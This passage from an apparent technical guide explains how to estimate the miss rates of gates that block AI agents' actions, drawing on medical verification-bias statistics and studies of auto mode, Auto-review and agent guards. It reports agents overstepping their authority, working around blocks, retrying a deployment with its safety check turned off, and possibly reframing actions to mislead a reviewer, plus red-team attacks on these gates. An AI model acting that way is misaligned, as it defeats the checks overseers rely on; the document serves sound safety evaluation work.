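If a team labels only the flagged actions, it will find no misses, and the gate's false negative rate will look like zero however bad the gate is. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when a patient's chance of getting the definitive test depends on the result of the test under study. Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan flags 100 of 500 patients. Of those, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the other 400 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. Begg and Greenes's method assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, cancer is as common in those without a biopsy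 as in those with one. That implies about 67 cancers among the 100 flagged patients and 50 among the other 400, so the corrected recall is 57%.

The method assumes that doctors did not choose patients for biopsy because of other signs of cancer, and it fails if they did. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that nobody can test this assumption on the study's own data if the doctors' reasons were not recorded. For a gate, the assumption is almost certainly false if the labelled allowed actions came from incident reports, because people reported those actions for the harm they caused. Applying their rate of harm to all allowed actions would greatly overstate the FNR. Labelling a random sample of allowed actions avoids this, because only chance decides which ones get a label.

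Reviewers also need to judge flagged and allowed actions by the same standard. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a quick test for elbow fractures, in which patients who tested positive were due an X-ray and those who tested negative were due a phone call 7 to 10 days later. Some patients who tested negative had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to recalculate the results, they found that a negative test ruled out a fracture less reliably than the study had reported. A team makes a similar mistake if it reviews every flagged action but counts allowed actions as benign unless someone complains.

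### Sampling the allowed actions by score

Most allowed actions get very low scores, so a simple random sample would contain few of the doubtful ones. It is more efficient to divide the actions into bands by score, label a random sample from each band, and weight the results up. Suppose a shadow log holds 100,000 actions:

| Band | Actions | Labelled | Found harmful | Actions per label | Estimated harmful |
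|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Near the threshold | 4,500 | 900 | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| Low score | 95,000 | 1,900 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,300 | 89 | | 125 |

If band $b$ holds $N_b$ allowed actions, and reviewers label $n_b$ of them and find $h_b$ harmful, then

$$\text{missed} = \sum_b N_b\,\frac{h_b}{n_b}, \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{\text{missed}}{\text{missed} + \text{caught}}.$$

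Here the gate caught 80 harmful actions and missed an estimated 45, so the estimated false negative rate is 45 of 125, or 36%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 9 of 89, or 10%.

The estimate is rough. The 95% Wilson interval for 9 in 900 corresponds to between 24 and 85 misses near the threshold, which alone would put the FNR between 23% and 52%. The low band adds even more uncertainty because each label there represents 50 actions. One harmful action in the low-band sample would have raised the estimated FNR to 54%, and two to 64%.

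Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in medical studies. In their example, 40 patients with a clear scan had biopsies, which found two cancers. If the biopsies had found only one, the corrected recall would have risen from 77% to 87%. They also cite a real study of a cervical cancer test, where one missed case would have reduced the reported corrected recall from 100% to 70%. In their simulations, a study of 5,000 patients that verified only a tenth of them was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100.

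Labelling errors in the low band distort the estimate just as much. If reviewers wrongly label two of the 1,900 actions harmful, they add 100 false misses to the estimate, so the second review of "harmful" labels matters most in this band.

Actions can still be divided into bands when the gate doesn't score them. With a two-stage gate like auto mode's, the actions that the first stage flags and the second clears form a natural middle band. In Anthropic's tests, about 8% of benign calls fell in this band. On the 52 real harmful actions, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full pipeline missed 17%, so about three-fifths of the pipeline's misses would also fall in this band. Reviewers would therefore find most of that gate's misses by reading only this small part of its traffic.

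Actions that the gate never examined, or whose check was skipped, need their own bands. A team comparing several gates on one log can also band actions by the combination of verdicts the gates gave. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends Begg and Greenes's method to three screening tests in much the same way.

### What a sample with no misses can show

Reviewers found nothing harmful among the 1,900 low-scoring actions, but that doesn't mean the other 93,100 were all benign. If a share $p$ of the band is harmful, a random sample of $n$ contains no harmful actions with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

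$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and applies it to reports of keyhole surgery. None of the reports recorded a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the results were compatible with a risk of 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the report.

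For the low band, the upper limit of 3 in 1,900 is about 0.16%, or 150 of the 95,000 actions. With 150 more misses, the FNR would be 195 of 275, or about 71%. The Wilson upper limit is somewhat higher because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side. The log is therefore compatible with a gate that misses a third of harmful actions or more than two-thirds.

Labelling ten times as many low-scoring actions and still finding none harmful would lower the limit on the FNR from 71% to 43%. At two minutes each, those 19,000 labels would take one reviewer more than 600 hours. Using the policy to narrow the band would take less work. If 90,000 of the low-scoring actions only listed folders or did something else that the policy could never count as harmful, reviewers could spend all 1,900 labels on the other 5,000. If they found none harmful, the limit on hidden misses would be about 8 instead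 of 150, and the limit on the FNR would be 40%. This works only if the policy is right about the 90,000.

By the same rule, a team needs about 60 harmful cases with none missed to show with 95% confidence that the FNR is below 5%, since 3 in 60 is 5%. With one miss it needs 93, and with two it needs 124. The cases have to be a random sample of the harmful actions that agents propose in live work. If harmful actions are as common as in the example (125 in 100,000), finding 60 would mean labelling about 48,000 actions, whatever their scores.

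### Constructing harmful cases

Most teams will not label 48,000 actions, so they build harmful test cases instead. They can insert a harmful action into a recorded session, or give an agent a task designed to get it to exceed its authority. Small details of the setup can change the result substantially.

*Ajar* (2026) compares defences for AI agents, including auto mode. Auto mode isn't available as a separate system, so the researchers tested it inside Claude Code, where they had to get the agent to propose each call they wanted judged. When they put the instruction to make a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. This fits its design, which treats what the user asks for as authorised. The researchers then moved the instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before the user's first message. The agent still never issued some of the calls,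 so auto mode's score covers fewer calls than the other defences' scores.

Whether a test tempts an agent to overstep depends just as much on wording. One scenario in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are junk, and one is an old backup of credentials that the agent should leave alone. Across matching scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without a consent declaration in the prompt and 0.0% with one. These rates measure how often the agent misbehaved, not how often a gate missed it, but they suggest that a team that writes unusually careful prompts may end up with almost no harmful actions to test its gate on.

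The team also has to choose what counts as one miss. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) scores each action against 23 blocking rules. If an action breaks two rules and the gate detects only one violation, the other counts as a miss for its rule. The gate would still block the action, so the paper's "hazardous-action miss rate" counts an action as missed only when the gate detects none of its violations. Provider errors count as misses too. The action-level rate is what matters for blocking, but the team can use the rule-level rate to find which rules need work.

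Timing can also distort the count of missed actions. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of whether a monitor should intervene when an agent introduces a risky change or only when it executes or publishes it. If an agent writes a script that deletes customer data and tries to run it ten steps later, a gate that stops the script from running prevents the harm, but a test that labels the writing step harmful would still record a miss. The test designer should decide in advance at which step the gate must act.

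### Auto mode's 17% and 5.7%

Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number" for auto mode's FNR. With 52 cases, it corresponds to about nine misses, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 30%. (The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

The 52 cases are actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged. They leave out harm that nobody noticed, so the 17% is probably too low. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases and used them to compare versions of the classifier's input, which probably lowered the figure further. On the other hand, Anthropic has since updated the classifier.

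Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company (95% interval, 4.4% to 7.3%). The attempts, many of them obfuscated, included web requests carrying sensitive data, pushes to untrusted servers and credentials hidden in web addresses. The lower rate makes sense because most of the real misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging whether the user had consented, and users rarely ask an agent to send their passwords to someone they don't know.

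The 11% miss rate from Anthropic's study of paid testers comes from a third kind of case, in which the researchers substituted plainly dangerous commands into permission prompts.

### Auto-review's recall

Trębacz and colleagues report recall for OpenAI's Auto-review on synthetic or partly synthetic cases. Recall was 90.3% on overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. On prompt injection (instructions planted by an attacker), it was 99.3% for three kinds of attack and 90.2% when deletions and tampering were included. The corresponding false negative rates are 9.7%, 0.7% and 9.8%. The post gives no sample sizes, so we can't calculate confidence intervals.

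Auto-review also scored 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a benchmark of agent sessions. A session counted as caught if Auto-review would have rejected any action in it, even a benign one rejected by mistake. This is more lenient than scoring single actions. For example, a gate with an independent 60% chance of catching each harmful action would catch 94% of sessions that contained three of them.

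OpenAI also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands when it red-teamed the system, using both human and automated testing to try to defeat it. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how often these worked.

### Apollo Research's retest

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot. It inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions, used existing benchmarks such as MonitoringBench, and ran more adaptive attacks. Its account includes no miss rates, but Anthropic published some in August 2026.

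Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and the rules for handling data. Apollo Research then tested the new version on a second set of attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

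The held-out result is the better evidence that the changes will work on new attacks, because Anthropic could have tailored its fixes to the shared ones. Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for the held-out set. If the old version had missed 12% of it, the new version would miss about 8% (half of the 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%). The attacks were meant to find the classifier's weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic.

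### Rates that measure more than the gate

Some published figures look like miss rates but measure the agent and the gate together. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks. Those models almost never attempted the harmful action, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch, and the 0% success rate is weak evidence about its FNR.

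When GPT-5.6 Sol had full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded. Auto-review mode therefore prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, though the sandbox may account for some of that reduction. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these figures.

The 720 attempts also provide less evidence than 720 independent trials would. If the ten runs of each scenario tend to end the same way, there are closer to 72 independent trials, and the rule of three gives a limit of about 4% instead of 0.4%.

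A test may also use a modified version of the gate. Wu and colleagues tested auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier model and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so their results reflect auto mode's rules and design more than the product people use.

### AmPermBench

The highest published miss rate comes from AmPermBench, a benchmark Ji and colleagues built to stress-test auto mode. It has four task families: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up artifacts (files left over from earlier builds). Each family has 32 prompts that vary how specifically the user names the target (four levels), how many things the action could affect (four levels) and how risky the environment is (two levels). All 128 prompts make the user's aim clear but leave the limits of what the agent may touch unclear.

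Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the prompts in auto mode and took 253 actions that changed something. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an article by the AI news outlet Machine Heart, gives the underlying counts. Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 harmful actions and missed 115, so its end-to-end false negative rate was 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 benign actions, or 19.8%.

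More than a third of the actions (93, or 36.8%) were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. On the 160 actions that the classifier did examine, the FNR was 70.3% and the false-positive rate 31.9%. Together, these figures imply the following split:

| | Harmful | Blocked | Missed | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined by the classifier | 91 | 27 | 64 | 70.3% |
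| Outside its coverage | 51 | 0 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 27 | 115 | 81.0% |

If the gate examines a share $c$ of the harmful actions and has recall $r$ on those, its end-to-end false-negative rate is $1 - cr$. Here $c$ is 64%, so even a perfect classifier would have missed 36% of the harmful actions. A classifier with the 83% recall that Anthropic measured on its real cases would have missed 47%. With that recall, the gate would still have missed 17% if it had examined every harmful action, so both its coverage and its classifier needed to improve.

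The coverage gap was widest in artifact cleanup, where the false-negative rate was 92.9%. The agent often lacked the command-line tool it expected, so it edited the files that recorded the system's state. How often this happens in live work depends on whether the important state is in files the agent can edit. In many companies, the state of job queues and running services is not kept in such files, so the gap may be narrower there than in the benchmark.

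Auto mode missed 94.4% of all harmful actions when the request concerned a single object and 77.6% when it covered the widest range of targets. Deleting one wrong branch looks less dangerous than deleting forty. Auto mode also wrongly blocked 34.8% of benign actions in high-risk environments, compared with 9.2% in low-risk ones. It seems to have reacted more to signs of danger than to whether the user had authorised the particular target.

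### Why the miss rates differ

| Gate and test | What counts as one case | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real harmful actions | Action | 17% |
| Auto mode, synthetic data theft | Action | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, plainly dangerous commands | Action | 11% |
| Auto mode, Apollo Research's attacks | Attack | 12%, then 7% |
| Auto mode, AmPermBench, examined only | Action | 70.3% |
| Auto mode, AmPermBench, end to end | Action | 81.0% |
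| Auto-review, overeager actions | Action | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, three kinds of prompt injection | Action | 0.7% |
| Auto-review, with deletions and tampering | Action | 9.8% |
| Auto-review, MonitoringBench (hard) | Session | 3.9% |

A gate's FNR depends on which harmful actions it has to judge, so different tests can give different rates. Similarly, a medical test's recall depends on how ill the patients are, which Pavlou and colleagues call the spectrum effect. They cite a review of 184 studies in which designs that recruited patients and healthy people separately overestimated a test's performance about threefold. Such studies tend to compare very sick patients with very healthy people, who are easy to tell apart.

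Constructed tests can make a gate look better or worse than it is. Stealing credentials is a clear violation, so a test full of such attempts will make a gate look good. Ji and colleagues built a harder test, AmPermBench, by placing authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. They describe its workload as different from Anthropic's and say that the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

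If harmful actions of type $k$ make up a share $m_k$ of all harmful actions, the overall rate is

$$\text{FNR} = \sum_k m_k\,\text{FNR}_k.$$

Auto mode's FNR was 5.7% on synthetic data theft and 81.0% on AmPermBench, a difference much too large to be chance. A mix of 85% synthetic data theft and 15% AmPermBench cases would give an FNR of 17%, the same as on the real cases. One gate can therefore produce all three figures, though nobody knows whether the real cases resemble that mix.

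The table can't be used to rank the two gates. Trębacz and colleagues measured Auto-review only on actions submitted to the reviewer, while AmPermBench also counts actions that auto mode never examined. The tests also used different cases, and both companies have since updated their gates.

### Combining sampled and constructed evidence

The random sample comes from the team's own work but contains few harmful actions, while the constructed cases contain many, in a mix that somebody chose. Pooling the two loses the benefit of both. For example, combining Anthropic's 9 misses in 52 real cases (17.3%) with its 57 misses in 1,000 synthetic ones (5.7%) would give a false-negative rate of 6.3%, close to the synthetic result.

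One way to combine them is to take the mix of harm types from the sample and the miss rates from the tests. In the example log, reviewers found 89 harmful actions. Weighting these by band gives the team a rough estimate of how much of its harm is data leakage, unauthorised deletion and so on. It can then test the gate on perhaps 100 constructed cases of each type and apply the formula above. If the result is far from the 36% estimated from the sample, the constructed cases are probably easier or harder to catch than the real ones.

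Constructed cases can also help with the low band, where the sample is weakest. Suppose the team runs 200 harmful cases through the gate, which flags 120, scores 70 near the threshold and gives 10 a low score. The ratio of flagged to near-threshold cases is 1.7, close to the 1.8 in the live log (80 to 45), so the constructed cases may be fairly realistic. If the live log has the same ratio of low-scoring harmful actions to other harmful actions (10 to 190), it would contain about 7 in the low band, and the FNR would be 39%.

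This estimate is more realistic than assuming either no hidden misses or 150. But it doesn't rule out 71%, because the low band may contain a kind of harm that the test's author didn't think of. The report should give the 39%, the assumption behind it, and the 71% limit from the sample alone.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using outside evidence in this way. Their approach is Bayesian and starts from a prior, which describes what the analyst believes before seeing the sample. When a sample contains no events, priors meant to express ignorance can give very different estimates. For the low band, two common ones give about 25 and about 50 expected misses. Winkler and colleagues therefore prefer to base the prior on the available knowledge and check how much the answer changes when the prior does. They also warn against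 using a cautious upper limit as an estimate. A team that chose between two gates by their upper limits might reject the better one because reviewers had labelled fewer of its allowed actions.

The constructed set needs to stay separate from the cases used to improve the gate, as in Apollo Research's retest. The nine misses found near the threshold are good material for new cases because they come from the team's own work. The team can vary the wording, the target and the user's request in each one. All variants of one miss should go into the same set, either for improving the gate or for testing it. Otherwise, the test would contain near copies of cases the developers had already fixed.

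## How agents behave once their actions are blocked

A shadow log doesn't record what an agent does after a block. Under enforcement, the gate also has to classify those later actions, so its error rates can differ from its rates in shadow mode.

### A block changes what comes next

The number of actions a gate blocks can change with the agent's behaviour, even when the gate's judgement is no better or worse. Suppose an agent uploads a file to a server that the gate doesn't trust. In shadow mode the upload succeeds, and the agent sends five more files to the same server, so the log shows six actions the gate would have blocked. Under enforcement, the agent might ask the user after the first denial, and the user might add the server to the trusted list, so the gate would block only one action. If the agent kept repeating the upload instead, the gate might block ten.

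Retries alone can double a gate's false-positive rate (FPR) once it starts blocking. Suppose a shadow log records 40 benign actions out of 10,000 that the gate would wrongly block, an FPR of 0.4%. If the agent retries after every wrong block under enforcement, and the gate blocks half of the retries, those 40 blocks lead to 20 more, then 10, and so on. The total is about 80 wrong blocks, an FPR of about 0.8%.

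Researchers call this kind of feedback performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a shift in the data caused by deploying the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

Their notation fits the gate well. Let $\theta$ stand for the gate, including its threshold and denial message, and let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the mix of actions that agents propose while that gate is enforcing. Let $\ell(Z;\theta)$ be 1 if the gate's verdict on action $Z$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The error rate under enforcement is what Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk:

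$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

They also define a decoupled risk, in which one model produces the data and another makes the predictions:

$$\text{DPR}(\theta,\theta') = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta').$$

If 0 stands for having no gate, a shadow run estimates $\text{DPR}(0,\theta)$, while the team wants to know $\text{PR}(\theta)$.

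If blocking replaces a share $\delta$ of the benign actions with different ones, the false-positive rate (FPR) can differ from its shadow-mode value by at most $\delta$. This limit is loose when the FPR is low, since replacing 1% of the benign actions could move an FPR of 0.4% to anywhere between zero and 1.4%. The limit is nearly useless for the false-negative rate (FNR), because a gate that catches 83% of harmful actions interrupts most of the sessions that contain one, so most later harmful attempts may differ from those seen in shadow mode.

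If agents and users haven't already changed their habits, the rates measured in shadow mode carry over until the first block in each session, because the gate hasn't yet interfered with the agent. A team can therefore use its shadow log to predict how many sessions will contain at least one block, but not how many blocks those sessions will contain.

### Five responses to a denial

Suppose a user asks an agent to share a test report with a colleague, and the gate denies an upload to a public file-sharing site.

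| Response | What the agent does | Result under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Same call again | Repeats the upload | Harmful if the gate misses it this time |
| Safer route | Saves the report in the team's own storage | Benign |
| Different route to the same result | Makes the report public by other means | Harmful |
| Question | Asks whether the report may be public | Benign, but interrupts the user |
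| Abandonment | Stops work on the request | Benign, if the agent says so |

After a denial, an agent may try a safer approach or look for another way to get the forbidden result. The two can look alike in a log because each appears as a new command. To tell them apart, reviewers have to compare what the command would achieve with what the policy forbids, so they need to see the denied action and the reason for the denial next to the steps that followed. Clinicians also sometimes look for another way to finish a task when a hard stop blocks them.

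Agents were working around safety checks before they had action gates. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent retried with the check turned off. So when auto mode denies an action, it also instructs the agent to respect the boundary in good faith and look for a safer path.

An agent can abandon a task honestly or dishonestly. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, checks that an agent reports the failure of a necessary tool and says it can't complete the task. An agent fails if it invents the missing information, or if it works around the failure and presents the result as complete. The rule against workarounds is too strict for most denials, because *AgentAbstain* applies it where the task can't be completed any other way, whereas a blocked agent often has a legitimate alternative. An agent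 that uses one should still tell the user what it did differently.

### Agents under operating-system limits

The largest of these experiments used no classifier. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 model-harness pairs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each pair attempted each task three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agent had administrator rights, an open network and a writable file system. The second level removed administrator rights. The third also limited the network to a list of approved sites and made most of the file system read-only.

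Seven tasks had no permitted solution at the strictest level. These are the results on the other 82:

| Outcome | No limits | Strictest limits |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Timeout | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Early stop | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents' success rate fell by 7.4 points, but they hardly ever gave up sooner. More of them ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. Successful runs with limits used 26% more tokens than successful runs without them, comparing the same pair on the same task.

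At the strictest level, a third of the trials with complete records (675 of 2,051) had at least one denial. Trials that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network denials, while those that lacked a privilege averaged 1.4 privilege denials. The number of denials can therefore depend heavily on how often agents retry one kind of action.

Davidovich and colleagues also read 200 restricted runs of GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, 100 on each of two tasks. The median cost roughly tripled on both, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source code when it couldn't download it. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

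The limits affected other pairs differently. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but it cost 167% more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and it cost 21% more. A team that tests blocking with one agent therefore can't assume that another will react similarly.

Operating-system limits differ from an action gate in several relevant ways. They apply fixed rules regardless of what the user asked for, and they return an error with no reason and no instruction against workarounds. Anything the agents could do within the limits was legitimate, so compiling a tool was a good response, but a gate that judges purpose might have to treat some workarounds as violations. The agents also had no user to ask.

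Davidovich and colleagues counted a failed run as an early stop only if its duration was in the shortest tenth for that task, so an agent that gave up after a long run would usually be counted as a wrong solution. The early-stop figure is therefore good evidence that denials don't make agents quit at once, but weaker evidence that they don't make agents quit at all.

### What the denial message changes

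The wording of a denial message affects how often the gate blocks, but shadow mode never sends one. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) checked tool calls against policies written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They ran five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks, once with a denial stating only that the call had not run and once with a denial giving the broken rule and a hint.

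| | Bare denial | Explained denial |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

With the same rules and models, agents given explanations ran into 27% fewer blocks than agents without them. They were also more likely to meet the missing requirement, for example by asking the customer to confirm, and then carry out the action properly (p = 0.02). Their task completion rate was two points higher, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Without any guard, agents completed 72.7% of tasks.

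The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse when denials came with explanations, falling from 75.9% to 71.2%. It failed 43 tasks with explanations that it solved with bare denials, but in 35 of those failed runs no action was denied, so the explanations can't have caused those failures. Each task ran once per condition with a simulated user, and small differences early in a conversation can change how it ends.

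A denial can also name a permitted next step. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) built a guard that uses a company manual to work out which steps are still missing. If an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the guard blocks the booking and suggests the distance check. On one set of office tasks, the model Gemma 4 succeeded in all five attempts on 51% of tasks without a guard, 62% with a guard that only enforced rules, and 72% with this one. Anand and colleagues found that agents under the other guards often kept repeating blocked calls. The rule-only guard and this one also interpreted tool outputs differently, so the suggestions may not explain all of the ten-point difference between them.

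Better feedback can also let more attacks succeed. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that can tell an agent to revise its plan, keeping the user's request and dropping whatever an attacker planted. With GPT-5.1 as the agent and malicious instructions in tool outputs, replacing an existing guard with theirs in the same framework raised task success from 52% to 73%, but also raised attack success from 3.5% to 11.4%. The tradeoff was far better with Qwen3-32B, where task success rose from 0.6% to 62% and attack success only from 4.2% to 6.1%.

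OpenAI has the most encouraging figure from live work. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex continues after an Auto-review denial and finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. The much lower figure in Sankar and colleagues' experiment, 9.1%, counts only denied actions that the agent later carried out properly, while Codex can succeed by taking another route. Codex also runs on much stronger models. Trębacz and colleagues don't explain how they decided that a solution was acceptable, which matters because the reviewer may approve a route that it should have denied.

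An agent could also use the explanation for a block to present the same action more favourably. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer. Auto mode's classifier is less vulnerable to this because it doesn't read the agent's prose.

### The same guard on fixed actions and in live runs

A guard can score well on a list of actions and still change little when it runs live. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guards for agents that operate a desktop computer. The best one, running on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, correctly classified 79.9% of a fixed set of 324 actions as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe.

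The same guard was then allowed to block actions during 45 live tasks. Each task had a safe solution and a tempting unsafe shortcut, such as clearing the whole browser history when the user had asked to clear only YouTube's.

| Outcome | No guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Unsafe completion | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Ended after repeated blocks | – | 2 (4.4%) |

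The guard made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. The other 42 outcomes stayed the same.

The agent's reactions explain only part of this disappointing result. On fixed actions from these same risky tasks, the guard was only 50% accurate, so it probably missed many of the shortcuts in the live runs too. The 79.9% came from an easier mix of actions. A team that sees a similar gap should check the gate's verdicts on the live actions before attributing the gap to the agent's reactions.

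Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *Guardian Agent Bench* with a guard that corrects faulty tool calls, such as those with missing information. They ran 580 scenarios with and without the guard. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 scenarios without it and passed 429. With the guard, 30 of the failed scenarios succeeded and only 2 of the passed ones failed. The recovery rate may not carry over to a gate that blocks harmful actions, because an agent can usually supply a missing customer number but not authorisation that the user never gave. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ran the guard and graded the results, which may have biased them in the guard's favour.

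*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on airline and retail customer service. A verifier intercepted non-compliant actions in up to 94% of conversations, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. After at least one block, they completed at most 21% of tasks, and in some settings almost none.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes from Sah and colleagues' study that a blocked agent will look for another plan that reaches the same goal and avoids the check. It rates the certainty of this finding as very low because nobody has replicated it. Some of the violations may also have a simpler explanation. After three rejected attempts in one turn, Sah and colleagues' system ran the last proposal anyway, so an agent could break the rules without finding a new plan.

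### How retries affect the miss rate

Each new attempt at a harmful action gives the gate another chance to miss it. Auto mode missed 17% of Anthropic's real harmful actions. If an agent makes three attempts and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1-0.17)^3 \approx 43\%.$$

If the misses are fully correlated, the gate gives the same verdict every time and the chance stays at 17%.

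The truth probably lies in between. Suppose the gate always misses 10% of harmful actions and misses each attempt at the others 7.8% of the time. It would still miss 17% of first attempts, but about 29% of harmful actions would get through within three attempts.

An exact repeat of a blocked command is likely to get the same verdict, because most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misreading the user's consent, and repeating a command doesn't change what the user said. A different command aimed at the same result gives the classifier a new input, so its misses may be less correlated across attempts. A team can estimate the correlation by running each harmful test case through the gate several times, first unchanged and then in different forms.

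These figures assume that the agent always tries again. Let $m$ be the chance of a miss on each attempt, $s$ the share of blocks after which the agent tries again for the same result, and $k$ the largest number of attempts. With independent misses, the chance that the harmful action gets through is

$$m\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\bigl[s(1-m)\bigr]^i.$$

| Share of blocks followed by another attempt | Chance of getting through in three attempts |
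|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 100% | 43% |

If an agent usually takes a safer route or asks the user when blocked, the effective miss rate stays close to the one from the shadow log. The share $s$ depends on the agent and the denial message, and the team can measure it only by blocking actions.

### Limits on repeated denials

A denial limit caps the number of attempts, and designers disagree about what should happen when an agent reaches it.

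| System | Limit | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session | The user gets prompts again; an unattended run ends |
| Codex Auto-review | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | The turn ends |
| Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's guard | 2 retries | The task ends |
| Naik and colleagues' guard | 2 retries | The call stays blocked and a person gets an alert |
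| Sah and colleagues' verifier | 3 attempts in a turn | The last proposal runs |

Running the last proposal suited Sah and colleagues' experiment, which needed conversations to continue, but it would defeat the purpose of a real gate.

OpenAI says that in Codex, any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. A limit on consecutive denials alone would therefore not cap the total, so the wider limit matters. That limit can still allow many attempts. If each harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of being missed, the chance that at least one of 20 got through would be about 98%. A team may want a lower total limit for actions that nobody can undo.

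Strict limits also stop legitimate work, and the shadow log is a misleading guide to how often. In shadow mode the agent moves on after a flagged action, so three flags in a row will be rare unless the task involves many similar actions. Under enforcement, the agent may retry a wrongly blocked action and be blocked again. If agents always retried and the gate blocked 80% of the retries, 64% of first wrong blocks would lead to three blocks in a row. Forty wrong blocks in a shadow log would then mean about 26 stopped sessions.

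Timeouts shouldn't count towards the limit. If they do, a slow network will look like an agent that refuses to accept a denial.

### Rehearsing blocks in a sandbox

A team can find out how its agent reacts before it blocks anything in live work. The shadow log supplies the starting points:

1. Choose sessions in which the gate would have blocked an action, some rightly and some wrongly. Rebuild the state just before the first would-be block in an isolated copy, with dummy credentials and stand-ins for outside services.
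2. Check that it is still possible to finish the task without a forbidden action.
3. Before each run, confirm that the gate blocks a known harmful action and allows a known benign one. Discard the run if either test fails.
4. Let the agent continue from the same point several times with blocking on and several times with it off.
5. Sort its responses into the five types and inspect the final state of the files and services.

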